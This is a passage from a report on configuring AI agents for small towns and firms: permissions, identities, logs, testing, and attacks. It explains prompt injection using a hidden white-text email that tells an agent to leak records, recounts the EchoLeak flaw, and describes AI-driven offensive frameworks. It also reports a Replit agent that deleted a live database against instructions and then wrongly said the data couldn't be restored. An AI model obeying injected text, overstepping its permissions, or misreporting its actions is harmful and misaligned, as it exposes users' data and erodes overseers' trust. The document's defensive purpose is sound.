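- who will read a sample of its replies once the novelty has worn off
- who will update the price list in January
- whether it may promise an unhappy client a refund
- what it should do with mail that isn't about appointments, complaints or invoices
- who can switch it off on a Saturday.

The technician assumes that the company will deal with these questions because they concern its business, while the office manager assumes that the MSP will because they concern the computer. Neither is being careless, since the contract requires the MSP to keep the agent running, and it does. When job applications start to arrive, the office manager tells the agent to sort them, and so settles the question about other mail without consulting anyone.

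A freelancer might have asked about refunds, since someone who bills by the hour is paid for the time spent learning how the office works. But the freelancer would be gone by January, when the prices change. Without an integrator, the office manager would probably have switched on an agent in software the company already had and accepted the defaults. The OECD survey suggests that working without an outside expert in charge is by far the most common approach, although the survey covers all kinds of AI, not just agents.

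The example is invented, but real firms leave similar things undecided. The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* reports a representative survey, from late 2024, of more than 5,000 firms with fewer than 250 staff in seven countries. In 31% of the firms, someone used generative AI. A third or fewer of those firms were training staff, setting internal guidelines or looking into the legal rules.

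### Whether outside help improves the result

A firm with no IT staff has good reason to use an integrator. An office manager may set up one mail agent in an entire career, while a technician may set up thirty and learn from mistakes, such as an agent that kept replying to a spammer. The MSP also already manages the firm's accounts, so it knows how to keep the agent away from the payslips, although the technician in the example did not do so. Half of the firms that didn't use generative AI told the OECD that their employees' lack of skills was a barrier.

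The argument against having an integrator configure the agent is that it understands mailboxes but not the cleaning business. It doesn't know, for example, that one elderly client will only open the door to a particular cleaner, and the office manager may not think to mention it. DePalma wants MSPs to look at a customer's whole business strategy, and complains that many small firms see AI as a way to save five minutes a day in Outlook. But learning a customer's trade takes time, and a flat monthly fee discourages MSPs from spending it. If asked, an office manager could shape the agent, as local staff shaped the tools in the German pilots.

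Only the Japanese part of the OECD survey comes close to testing whether hiring an expert is enough. Bianchini and colleagues compared 1,195 firms, allowing for differences in size, industry and other characteristics. Firms where staff drove the move to digital tools were more likely to use AI than firms with no clear process. Firms where experts or consultants led the move showed no clear difference from firms with no clear process. Firms that trained their own staff also tended to be further along with digital tools in general. These results don't support the idea that hiring an expert is enough, but they are correlations, the number of firms led by experts was probably small, and the comparison covers whether firms used AI, not how well they used it.

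The cleaning company would probably do best to have an MSP manage the accounts and access, and to pay an office manager for a few hours a month to write the instructions and read the replies. The MSP's quote is unlikely to include those hours, so the owner has to budget for them separately.

Some firms may set up agents without an integrator. In the OECD's late 2024 survey, 14% of firms said that generative AI had reduced their reliance on outside contractors, and in the survey by Bianchini and colleagues, 21% of firms used it to make up for digital skills they lacked. An AI model can now draft decent instructions for a mail agent in seconds, but somebody still has to supply details about the firm's clients, such as that one of them will only let in a particular cleaner.

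## What is decided when an agent is configured

Whoever sets up an agent has about ten things to decide, from its instructions to who can switch it off. The platform supplies a default for most of them, so a technician or office manager can publish a working agent after thinking about only two or three. The defaults below come mainly from Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Workspace Studio, which are part of office software that many small organisations already pay for. Both companies change their defaults often, so those described here may have changed since the dates given.

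Microsoft (2026) lists ten mistakes it repeatedly sees in customers' agents and illustrates them with a help desk agent. Somebody in the support team connects the agent to an internal database so it can look up customer details, then turns off the sign-in requirement because only colleagues will use the agent. Microsoft counts more than half of the ten mistakes in this simple agent. It doesn't say how common each mistake is, and several of the remedies are its own security products.

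### Purpose, instructions and documents

For the invented town of 8,000, the instructions might tell the agent to answer questions about town services from the supplied documents, file repair requests, and give the town office's phone number when the documents don't contain an answer. They might also tell it never to promise a repair date or discuss individual residents. Writing these instructions could take an afternoon, mostly because somebody has to ask the office staff what they would tell a caller.

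Leaving the instructions field blank or reusing another customer's text is quicker than writing new instructions. Microsoft warns that an agent without instructions may use connected systems in ways nobody planned. The cleaning company's technician reused the dental practice's instructions. The resulting text doesn't mention refunds, so the agent might promise one to an unhappy client.

Some of an agent's instructions are easy to overlook. According to Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents*, an agent chooses its tools mainly by their descriptions, so a vague description can make it choose the wrong one. The event that starts an agent can also carry instructions, which may contradict the general ones.

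A model usually follows a written rule, but not always. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies published guidance that recommends both explicit "do-not-do" rules and hard limits in the software. If the town's agent must never close a repair ticket, it is safest not to connect the tool that closes tickets.

The builder also chooses which documents the agent uses. ICMA advises small governments to use adopted, up-to-date policies rather than drafts. The town could keep these in one folder and make one employee responsible for replacing old files. If the builder connects the whole shared drive instead, which takes less effort, the agent may quote a fee schedule that the council voted down.

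On 16 November 2026, Google's default settings allowed the AI steps in an automation to search both public websites and any Workspace content the user could open. Administrators can turn off either source. If web search is on, a resident who asks about bin collection might get the collection day for another town with the same name.

### Whose identity the agent uses

A connector signs in to the other system with somebody's account, and the agent can then do whatever that account allows. In Copilot Studio, the account can belong to the person using the agent or the person who built it. If it is the user's, an employee who can't open the payroll can't get payroll data through the agent either, but if it is the builder's, everyone who uses the agent has the builder's access.

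On 7 May 2026, Microsoft's agents used the user's account by default, and builders who switched an agent to their own account saw a warning. Administrators can block the switch, but this block is off by default, according to a Microsoft notice republished by the IT company itelio.

Builders have understandable reasons to run agents on their own accounts. In *How can I publish a CoPilot from Studio*, a question on a Microsoft forum, Duffy (2026) wanted an agent to look things up in ServiceNow, a system for handling service requests. Duffy had read-only access and colleagues had none, so the agent kept asking them for a connection they didn't have. Sharing read-only access may do little harm, but sharing an administrator's access is dangerous.

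Microsoft's safe default suits an assistant for employees, but not an agent that serves the public or works unattended, so neither of the invented organisations could keep it. Residents have no accounts in the town's repair system, so the agent needs a stored account to file their requests. The cleaning company's agent starts when an email arrives, with nobody signed in, and Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* states that such triggers work only with the builder's credentials. Microsoft warns that agents that run in the background fail if an administrator forbids those credentials.

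A better solution is to create a separate account for the agent, give it access only to what the agent needs, and use it to set up the connectors. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends a distinct identity for every agent. A separate account takes longer to set up and may require another licence. Using an existing administrator account is easier for the technician, but that account may have access to every mailbox in the company, and the agent may stop working when the technician leaves and the MSP closes the account.

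As of 16 November 2026, a new automation (a "flow") in Google Workspace Studio could by default read, modify and share whatever its creator could, including files and email. A flow created by the cleaning company's owner would start with access to all of the owner's data. Administrators can block this access by default, but Google warns that most flows would then stop running. They can also restrict flows one at a time, which is safer, but somebody has to do it.

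Even ordinary employees have access to more than they use. In Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), an analysis of 2.4 million workers, people used only 4% of their permissions over 90 days, and 31% could modify or delete sensitive data. The report warns about agents inheriting this access. Oso has an interest in the subject, but the warning is sound because an agent that searches everything it can reach will find an old folder of payslips that a person might never open.

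### What each connector can read and change

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal to a 1975 work by Saltzer and Schroeder. Organisations settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software could work out the permissions each time, and the paper's tests suggest this is feasible. The town's agent has a narrow job, so a short, fixed list of permissions would be enough.

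The table shows what that list might contain if the agent also emailed confirmations and told residents when the repair crew was working. The third column follows patterns described by the Australian Signals Directorate and by *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agent connectors. Their examples include a mail summariser that can also send and delete, a database tool that can fetch any record, and a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings. The table applies these examples to a town. Nobody has counted how many towns make these choices.

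| Connector | Access the task needs | Access builders often give | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Read one folder of adopted documents | Read everything the builder's account can open | The agent quotes a draft budget or a personnel file |
| Repair system | Create a request; look up one ticket's status by its number | Read, change and close every request | The agent closes the wrong ticket, or tells a resident which neighbour complained |
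| Mail | Send a fixed confirmation text from one address | Read, send and delete mail in the clerk's mailbox | The agent reveals a letter about somebody else's unpaid water bill |
| Crew calendar | See which days the crew is working | Read all staff calendars | A resident learns that the clerk has a hospital appointment |
| Web search | None, or the town's own website | Search any public website | The agent gives another town's rules as this town's |

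Some repair systems may offer only full access or none. In that case, the agent could email each request to the crew in a fixed format, and an employee could enter it into the system. This saves less time, but a mistake by the agent could no longer damage existing records.

A mail agent can answer a new email without access to the rest of the mailbox, because the trigger can pass on the email's contents. *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio*, a practitioner's guide, recommends leaving only the reply and send functions on and turning off the ones that list or open messages. At the cleaning company, an agent set up this way couldn't read the payslips and alarm codes already in the mailbox. It also couldn't look up a client's earlier messages, which might sometimes annoy the client.

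If an agent can choose who it sends messages to, an attacker could trick it into sending out internal data. Microsoft includes this setup among its ten mistakes. The cleaning company could probably manage with an agent that can only reply to messages.

Surveys suggest that excessive access is common in large organisations, though security vendors were involved in most of them and none covers small towns or firms. The research firm EMA and the vendor Cequence surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at large companies and found that 94% were confident their agents did not have too much access, but only 33% gave them least privilege, according to TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*. In another survey, commissioned by the vendor Zenity, 53% of organisations had had agents exceed their intended permissions, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than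 Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Many of these agents may simply have had wider settings than anyone realised.

InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* (2026) covers a study by Teleport, which sells products for managing access. In the study, based on interviews with 205 security and platform leaders, companies that gave AI systems excessive access had 4.5 times as many security incidents as those that didn't. The comparison doesn't show that the access caused the incidents, because companies that are careless about permissions are probably careless about other things too.

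*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examined software that follows the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and found that it often ran with more privileges than it needed. Access also tends to grow, because new features need more permissions and nobody removes the old ones.

An agent may pick a tool with more privileges when a more limited one would be enough. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents did this in over 30% of cases. Giving an agent only the limited tool prevents this mistake.

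None of these studies counts how many agents still run on their platform's default settings.

### Who can talk to it and what starts it

As of 7 May 2026, a new agent in Copilot Studio required a Microsoft sign-in, and only its builder could use it until they shared it. These are good defaults for an agent that only staff use. Builders often turn off the sign-in for a test and forget to turn it back on, or share the agent with the whole organisation because that is faster than choosing names.

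The town's agent has to be open to everyone. According to Microsoft's help page on sign-in, an agent without sign-in can reach only public information. But in Microsoft's own help desk example, an agent without sign-in draws on an internal database, probably because a connector with a stored account still works when the user is anonymous. The town should therefore assume that anyone on the internet can use every permission its agent has.

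Somebody also has to decide who may create agents. According to Atlassian's *Rovo agent permissions and governance*, everyone in the organisation can create them in Rovo by default. That may be fine in a company of 12 people, as long as someone keeps a list of the agents.

The builder decides which event, or trigger, starts the agent. A resident's message starts the town's agent. Other agents start when a file appears, an email arrives or a set amount of time passes. Microsoft advises builders to narrow these conditions. For example, the cleaning company could have its agent start only when an email arrives at a separate address for appointments. Most job applications would then go to the ordinary mailbox, and nobody would be tempted to have the agent sort them. A published agent reacts every time its trigger occurs, so the builder has to test it before publishing.

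### Approvals, logs and spending

In Copilot Studio, each tool has an option called "Ask the end user before running". It is off by default, and Microsoft recommends it for sensitive areas and for changes made on a user's behalf. When it is on, the agent asks the person chatting with it to confirm before the tool runs. A resident could catch a wrong address this way, but the option would not protect against a resident who wants something improper, because that resident would agree.

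Staff approval needs a different mechanism. A roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026) describes a switch that pauses a chosen tool until a person approves or denies the action. The entry still listed the switch as in development, with release planned for September 2026. Approval requests would appear wherever the agent runs, such as Teams, Microsoft's chat program. The entry doesn't explain who would approve requests when the agent runs on a public website.

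The Australian Signals Directorate says the people who design or run the agent, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. It recommends requiring approval where mistakes would be harmful or hard to undo. The town's agent could file a repair request without asking, since the crew can delete a duplicate, but it should get the clerk's approval before sending a message to every household. Requiring approval for every action takes up the staff time that the agent was supposed to save.

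Copilot Studio saves transcripts of conversations automatically, but Microsoft deletes them after 30 days unless the customer changes the period. Under the default, if a resident complains after six weeks that the agent gave the wrong deadline, the transcript will already have been deleted. Keeping transcripts longer helps the town investigate complaints but means storing more personal information, so the town should choose the period deliberately.

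A bigger gap in the logs is that transcripts leave out answers based on documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, according to Microsoft's help page. If the town kept its rules there, the log would omit many of the answers that residents are most likely to dispute. The page also lists agents for Microsoft 365 Copilot among those that leave no such transcripts. A builder can check for these gaps before launch by asking the agent a few questions and looking for the answers in the log.

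The people who build an agent cannot always read its logs. *Copilot Extensibility FAQ’s*, guidance for UK health organisations, says that builders have no access to records of users' interactions, but that each organisation's key contacts can request audit logs. The town and its integrator should agree in advance who can get the logs.

An agent can also run up a bill when nobody is using it. Microsoft counts each message from a trigger as usage, so an agent that starts every ten minutes receives 144 messages a day, or 4,320 in a 30-day month, even if it finds nothing to do. Checking once an hour would cut this to 720 a month. Administrators can monitor usage or block triggers. On a public website, strangers and automated programs can add to the usage. A spending limit caps the bill, but the agent may stop answering when it reaches the limit, so the page should show the office's phone number.

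### Who updates it and who can switch it off

Microsoft's list of ten mistakes includes agents whose owner has left the organisation. These agents may keep answering people and using data with nobody responsible for them. Microsoft (2025) announced a change for late 2025 that lets administrators transfer a shared agent to a new owner, but someone first has to notice that the old owner has left. A small organisation could add agents to the list of things an employee hands over when leaving.

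In the town, the agent's owner is probably a technician at the integrator. The clerk may be able to remove the chat window from the website, but that doesn't switch the agent off. If the agent needs no sign-in, anyone with its direct link can still use it. The town needs either a login with permission to stop the agent or a number it can call, even on weekends, to reach someone who can.

Google describes the effect of pausing a flow in two different ways. Its page on flows states that pausing data access stops current and future runs. Its page on work agents, another kind of agent in Workspace Studio, states that a paused flow can still run but can't use Google data. The difference matters if the flow also sends information to another company's software. The simplest way to find out what pausing does is to pause the agent once before launch.

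### What a template copies to 60 towns

An integrator with 60 towns will configure one agent, perhaps carefully, and copy it rather than fill in all these settings 60 times. Four extra hours of work on that template would come to four minutes per town. Few small towns could get four extra hours of configuration work on their own.

The copy can contain more than the integrator intended. According to Google's *Allow people to share flows in Workspace Studio*, a person who receives a shared flow gets a copy that includes the owner's text, email addresses and links to files. If the template still contained the first town's crew address, the second town's streetlight reports would go to the wrong crew, which would soon complain. An overly broad mail permission would be copied just as easily, but the towns might not notice it for years.

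If the integrator gives every town its own copy of the template, a correction to the original helps only future customers until somebody edits the 60 existing copies. A shared configuration avoids that work, but a bad edit would also reach every town, so the integrator could first try each change in one or two towns for a week.

A good template would fix the choices that should be the same everywhere, such as not connecting the tool that closes tickets. It would leave blanks for the crew's address, the office's phone number, the documents and the opening hours, and a local employee would check what is entered. Each town should have its own account for the connectors, so that one town's agent can't open another town's records.

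The guidance for UK health organisations similarly tells them to select carefully among a set of connectors, even though the set has passed a risk assessment and is on by default. A central check can establish that a mail connector is acceptable in general, but not whether a particular agent needs one.

### Testing before launch and after a model change

ICMA advises small governments to try AI tools internally before offering them to the public. A useful test for the town could start with 20 real questions from the office's phone notes and emails, with the spelling mistakes left in. The clerk writes down the right answer or action for each one before seeing what the agent does. The set might include:

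- "light out on mill ln AGAIN", which should produce one repair request with the right address
- a question about bin collection in a week with a public holiday
- a question that the documents don't answer, to see whether the agent gives the phone number or invents something
- "who complained about my dog?", which the agent should decline to answer
- a request to close a neighbour's repair ticket, which the agent should be unable to do
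- a question about an emergency, like the one that Benny, the chatbot in Athens, Ohio, couldn't answer.

The tester has to check the repair system as well as the agent's replies, because the agent may tell a resident it has filed a request when it hasn't. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that the same prompt can lead to different actions, so important questions are worth asking several times.

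A 20-question test will reveal a missing document or a wrong phone number, but can easily miss rarer errors. An agent that gets one question in 20 wrong has about a 36% chance of answering all 20 correctly (0.95 to the power of 20). An integrator can do better by collecting questions from all its towns and running the common ones on the template. Each town would then need to test only its local details.

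An agent's test pass applies to the model it was tested with, and the supplier may replace that model. Microsoft periodically changes the default model in Copilot Studio and lets customers keep the old one for up to a month. In October 2025, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the default for most customers, but its US government clouds still had GPT-4o as the default on 15 June 2026. An American town's agent may therefore run on a different model from the one its integrator uses for demonstrations.

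Choosing a particular model doesn't prevent this. According to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a republished Microsoft notice, agents that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 were to move automatically to Sonnet 4.6 from 30 May 2026. Customers had 30 days beforehand to test the new model and could postpone the move once, until 30 June. Settings would stay the same, but Microsoft warned that the tone, format and quality of replies might change.

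The town should run its 20 questions again during that period and compare the results with those saved from the first test. This might take an hour or two, but somebody has to know the change is coming, and Microsoft's notice may reach only the integrator. The cyber agencies recommend being able to return to a working version, but this is impossible once the supplier withdraws the old model. If the agent then fails the test, the builder can rewrite its instructions, choose another model, or disconnect the repair tool until the agent passes.

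## How agents are attacked and what security small organisations have

An attacker can reach an agent through the text it reads, the credentials it uses or a company that supplies it. An agent can also do damage without being attacked. Small organisations rarely publish what went wrong, so the best-documented cases tend to involve their suppliers. A large case in October 2026 involved a backup product, but the attacker exploited the kind of standing access that agents also need.

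### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text, placed in a document, web page or message, that an agent reads as an instruction. Suppose the invented town of 8,000 lets its agent read the office mailbox as well as messages from the website. Someone emails a complaint about a pothole and adds below it, in white letters on a white background, a request to send the latest letters about unpaid water bills to an outside address. The clerk who opens the email sees only the complaint, but the agent also receives the hidden request.

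The trick can work because the town's instructions and the resident's email reach the model as one long text. Developers train models to give the town's instructions priority, but no fixed barrier inside the model separates instructions from text it should only read. Most attempts fail, but that is weak protection when an attacker can make many with almost no effort or money. If each email had a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent 100 different versions would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^100), assuming the attempts are independent.

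The harm the email can do depends on the agent's tools. If the town's agent can only create repair requests, the worst outcome is that a crew goes looking for a pothole that doesn't exist. The agent can leak the letters only if it can both open old mail and send messages to an address the attacker chooses. Removing either ability stops this attack, regardless of how the model responds to the email.

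Official warnings describe the same danger. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its foreign partners, gives the example of a phishing email that gets a mail-reading agent to download malware. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning from 5 December, lists emails, vendor invoices and customer tickets as places where attackers can hide prompts. The invented cleaning company is more exposed than the town by that list, because its agent handles invoices. Neither document describes a real victim of prompt injection.

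In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot drew on that email, it could send internal data to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that none had been affected. A small firm using Copilot would probably not have known that it had been exposed or that the flaw had been fixed.

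### Stolen credentials and compromised suppliers

Someone who steals a connector's credential, such as a password, key or token, can go straight to the mailbox or permit database and do whatever the agent was allowed to do, without having to trick the agent. The agent's instructions and approval steps can't prevent this because the thief bypasses the agent. A credential is more useful to a thief when the agent has broader permissions.

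The simplest way to get a password is to guess it. On 13 and 14 October 2026 an attacker tried passwords on the Microsoft 365 accounts of four law firms, according to IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026), which relays findings by the security firm Huntress. Huntress saw no successful sign-ins, and the only harm to the firms was apparently that the attempts locked two accounts.

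A day later, the same internet address appeared in a far more successful operation. ConnectWise sells software that MSPs use to run their customers' IT. One of its products, Cloud Backup (formerly SkyKick), copies a customer's Microsoft 365 data so that an MSP can restore it. Copying and restoring this data requires permission to read and change mailboxes and files. ConnectWise kept the product's credential in its own Microsoft account, and that one credential worked for every customer who had installed the product.

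On the morning of 15 October, an attacker used the stolen access to move from one customer's account to the next within seconds. Huntress took this speed as a sign that a script was working through a list. The attacker faced no password prompt or second login step because no person was signing in. The customers had done nothing to cause the theft.

Counts of the victims vary. Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 customers by the evening of 16 October. Security Buzz's later report is headlined *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026). A "tenant" is one customer's separate area in Microsoft's cloud. An FBI notice reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reports more than 2,250 attempted sign-ins. These figures are compatible, since the lowest is an early count and the highest includes failed attempts. None of them measures how much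 data the attacker took.

ConnectWise responded by shutting down Cloud Backup and two related services on 17 October. *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running* (Burke, 2026) reports that this cut off thousands of MSPs. To reconnect, each MSP had to grant access again for every customer. This took 5 to 10 minutes per customer, so an integrator with 60 towns would need 5 to 10 hours. Cloud Backup returned 11 days later, on 28 October, according to *ConnectWise CTO* (Kovar, 2026). Microsoft blamed the attack on a group aligned with the Chinese state.

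Even MSPs that were not affected lost time checking. *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (Burke, 2026) describes the search at Progressive Computing, an MSP in Yonkers, New York. The company had used SkyKick on a couple of projects but couldn't say offhand whether any customer still had it, so its staff assumed the worst and needed several hours to establish that nobody was affected. One customer did have a SkyKick product, but it was a different one and already disabled. A list of the outside programs that can access each customer's systems would have shortened the search, and a town could keep such a list on one page.

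This was a general IT failure, and no AI agent leaked anything. The case matters for agents because an integrator that runs them for many customers may hold the same kind of credential. A well-configured mail agent needs less access than a backup product. But if someone gives the agent full control of every mailbox to save time, an attacker who breaches the integrator gets much the same access as in this case.

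### What shared access does to the risk

Suppose the integrator's agent uses a separate credential in each of its 60 towns, and each credential has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. The integrator can expect 0.6 breached towns a year (60 × 0.01) and has a 45% chance of at least one breach (1 − 0.99^60). If the agent uses a single credential for all 60 towns, also with a 1% chance of theft, the expected number of breached towns is still 0.6. The chance of any breach drops to 1% a year, but a breach would affect all 60 towns at once.

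| Per year | 60 separate credentials | One shared credential |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of breached towns | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of at least one breach | 45% | 1% |
| Chance that all 60 towns fall together | practically zero | 1% |
| Expected days of outage, all towns combined | about 0.6 | 18.3 |

The last row assumes that one technician needs a day to clean up each town and that the town's agent stays off until then. Separate breaches rarely overlap, so each keeps an agent off for about a day. After a shared breach, the first town waits one day and the last waits 60, for a total of 1,830 days (1 + 2 + … + 60). With a 1% yearly chance of a shared breach, the expected outage is 18.3 days a year, about 30 times as many as with separate credentials. To reduce the outage to the same level, the integrator would have to cut the yearly chance of the shared credential being stolen from 1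 in 100 to about 1 in 3,000.

Each town has a 1% chance of a breach each year under either arrangement, so the two look alike from the town hall. The shared credential can even seem safer, because the integrator may go many years without a breach. Over ten years, though, it carries a nearly 10% chance of a breach that hits all 60 towns at once. A town clerk would discover the difference only then, when every town needed help from the same technician.

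The 1% is only an illustration, and the real risk to a shared credential could be higher or lower. An integrator can guard one credential more carefully than 60, for instance by keeping it in special hardware and replacing it often. But a thief would go to far more trouble for a key to 60 towns than for a key to one. Separate credentials also help only if they are kept separately. If the technician keeps all 60 in a file on one laptop, whoever steals the laptop gets them all.

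### Damage without an attacker

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent's messages then indicated that the data couldn't be restored, but the restore function worked when Lemkin tried it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating the database that its agents experiment on from the one that customers rely on.

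The loss was small in the end because a recoverable copy existed. The agent had been told in plain language not to do what it did, but its permissions allowed it, and any small organisation could make the same mistake. Lemkin's experience is also a reason to check the system itself after an accident rather than rely on the agent's account.

Narrow permissions and backups protect against this sort of damage. Multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, doesn't, because the agent is an authorised user. The backups have to be somewhere the agent can't reach, or it might delete them along with the originals. A small organisation will probably have to pay for a backup service, which needs the broad access that made the ConnectWise theft so serious. The cleaning company is still better off with one, because losing two years of client records to a mistake would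 hurt it more than 11 days without backups. It could also keep an extra copy on a disconnected drive, updated once a month, which costs very little.

### The rise in attacks since September 2026

Attackers use agents too. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September in its blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which a model looks for weaknesses in a target's systems and tries to exploit them one after another. Security testers originally built such programs to check their clients' defences. An attacker who combines one with a cheap open model, or with illegally resold access to a better model, can sustain an attack at low cost.

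Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, gives an example from the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker picked a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it where to look. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how an application passed input to its database.

The FBI's November notice covers ARTEX, a framework that attackers have used since at least August. Some attackers gained administrator-level access less than three hours after choosing a target. ARTEX lets people with little technical skill attack many organisations at once. Its developer took down the original code in October, but copies still circulate. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. The FBI counts the ConnectWise theft among the ARTEX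 campaigns.

Local governments are among the victims. By November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, critical infrastructure operators, and state, local, tribal and territorial governments, according to its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). In December, the FBI warned of a broader set of AI-run campaigns that had been under way since at least October, with government and law enforcement among the targets. The FBI warning calls AI "super intelligence", a term that *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) traces to an executive order. Agencies in Switzerland, Italy and Germany have issued similar alerts, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026).

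Several national agencies now describe the same rise from their own casework, so it is hard to doubt, but they give few figures for its size. "Marked" and "numerous" could mean dozens of incidents or thousands, and CISA doesn't separate towns from state governments. On 3 November British officials were still warning of a surge to come, and experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the growing number of known flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later the NCSC described a rise that had begun in September. Reports may have taken time to reach it.

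The attackers exploit known flaws that the victims could have fixed, and the NCSC believes good ordinary practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises the agency's view that AI has reduced the margin for error of organisations that neglect the basics. This is especially bad for small organisations. A town of 8,000 used to have some protection because skilled intruders had better uses for their time. When a program can carry out an attack in 90 minutes without taking any of its owner's time, the intruder no longer has to choose between targets.

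### What the guidance recommends and what small organisations have

The joint guidance on agents recommends that organisations introduce them gradually and confine them to low-risk tasks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's online summary adds strict limits on privileges, continuous monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight. A summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, also mentions rigorous testing throughout an agent's life, including by people who try to break it. The NCSC's own advice, reprinted by New Business, is shorter and easier for a small organisation to follow. It recommends starting small and making sure the incident plan covers an agent that fails, is misused or runs out of control.

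In August 2025 NIST, the US standards institute, proposed more detailed sets of security controls for AI systems, with separate sets for single agents and for groups of agents. It drew them from a catalogue of more than a thousand controls. An integrator might use these sets, but a clerk who also runs payroll will not.

Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that, under the joint guidance, agents should ideally handle only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Some current uses already go beyond this, as Borken's care applications and the British councils' support plans for children contain sensitive data. Staff check the results, which reduces the risk of a wrong decision but does little to prevent a data leak.

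The FBI's December warning contains the most demanding rule. Under it, any internal system that reads untrusted outside information "must be architecturally barred" from making payments, changing records or altering settings unless a person validates the action. "Architecturally" means the software must block the action until then, and a line in the agent's instructions isn't enough. The cleaning company's agent breaks this rule every day, because it reads clients' emails and moves their appointments. Read strictly, the rule might even bar the town's agent from filing a repair request on its own.

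That seems excessive for repair requests, since the crew can delete a false one in seconds, but it is right for invoices. Appointments fall in between, because a forged email could send a cleaner to the wrong house or leave an elderly client waiting. The office manager could approve the day's changes together every afternoon, which would take a few minutes and probably catch most forged requests.

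The two American agencies, CISA and the FBI, also recommend measures that apply to AI agents and other systems alike. CISA wants organisations to install security updates promptly, expose fewer systems to the internet, and adopt multi-factor login that fake websites can't intercept. The FBI recommends replacing permanent credentials with short-lived ones, each limited to one task. It also recommends that software cut off compromised credentials automatically and that people review the case afterwards.

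Published figures suggest that many small organisations lack basic security measures, although they cover IT in general, not agents. In the British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey for 2025, about 40% of businesses used two-factor login and fewer than a quarter had a formal plan for responding to incidents. These averages mainly describe small firms, since most British businesses are very small. Nobody seems to have measured how many small firms keep usable logs of what their agents do.

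*SMBs Hit a Cybersecurity Breaking Point as 91% Fear AI-Driven Attacks*, a WatchGuard press release on an April 2026 survey, reports that 54% of organisations couldn't monitor their systems and respond around the clock, 75% had had at least one security incident in the past year, and 48% relied on an MSP to supplement their own staff. WatchGuard is a vendor that sells through MSPs, so it gains from alarming numbers. The press release also slightly inflates the sample, which is "nearly 1,000" people at the top but 842 in the methods section.

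For small organisations, however, 54% is probably too low, because the respondents were IT and security professionals, and a firm of 12 with no IT staff has nobody who could have answered. A town hall is staffed for perhaps 40 of the week's 168 hours, so nobody would notice an alarm during the other 76% of the time. A three-hour attack that began at six on a Friday evening would be over long before the clerk returned on Monday.

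Few towns could pay for a night shift of security staff. An MSP or a specialist firm can watch many customers at once, and this part of WatchGuard's sales pitch is sound, although the customer has to check that the contract includes nights and weekends. The FBI's advice on automatic cut-offs suits small organisations even better, because cut-offs work when no one is on duty. However, a false alarm at the weekend would switch off the town's agent until Monday, and residents would have to leave a message to report a problem such as a broken streetlight.

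Multi-factor login is still the best first security purchase because it would stop many password attacks. But it protects people's accounts, and agents sign in without a person, so it could not have stopped the ConnectWise thief. A small organisation that has followed the usual advice and turned it on for every employee may believe it is protected, even though several programs can still sign in with their own credentials.

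### Whether large cloud suppliers are safer

All this arguably overstates the danger of depending on suppliers. A town that ran its own mail server would have to install every security update itself, and attackers can now find the ones it missed within hours. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that major technology providers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and no clerk could keep up with that. In an earlier assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the agency expected attacks on systems without the latest fixes to increase and security "at scale" to matter more, which favours large suppliers. EchoLeak also supports this view, since Microsoft fixed Copilot for every customer without their help.

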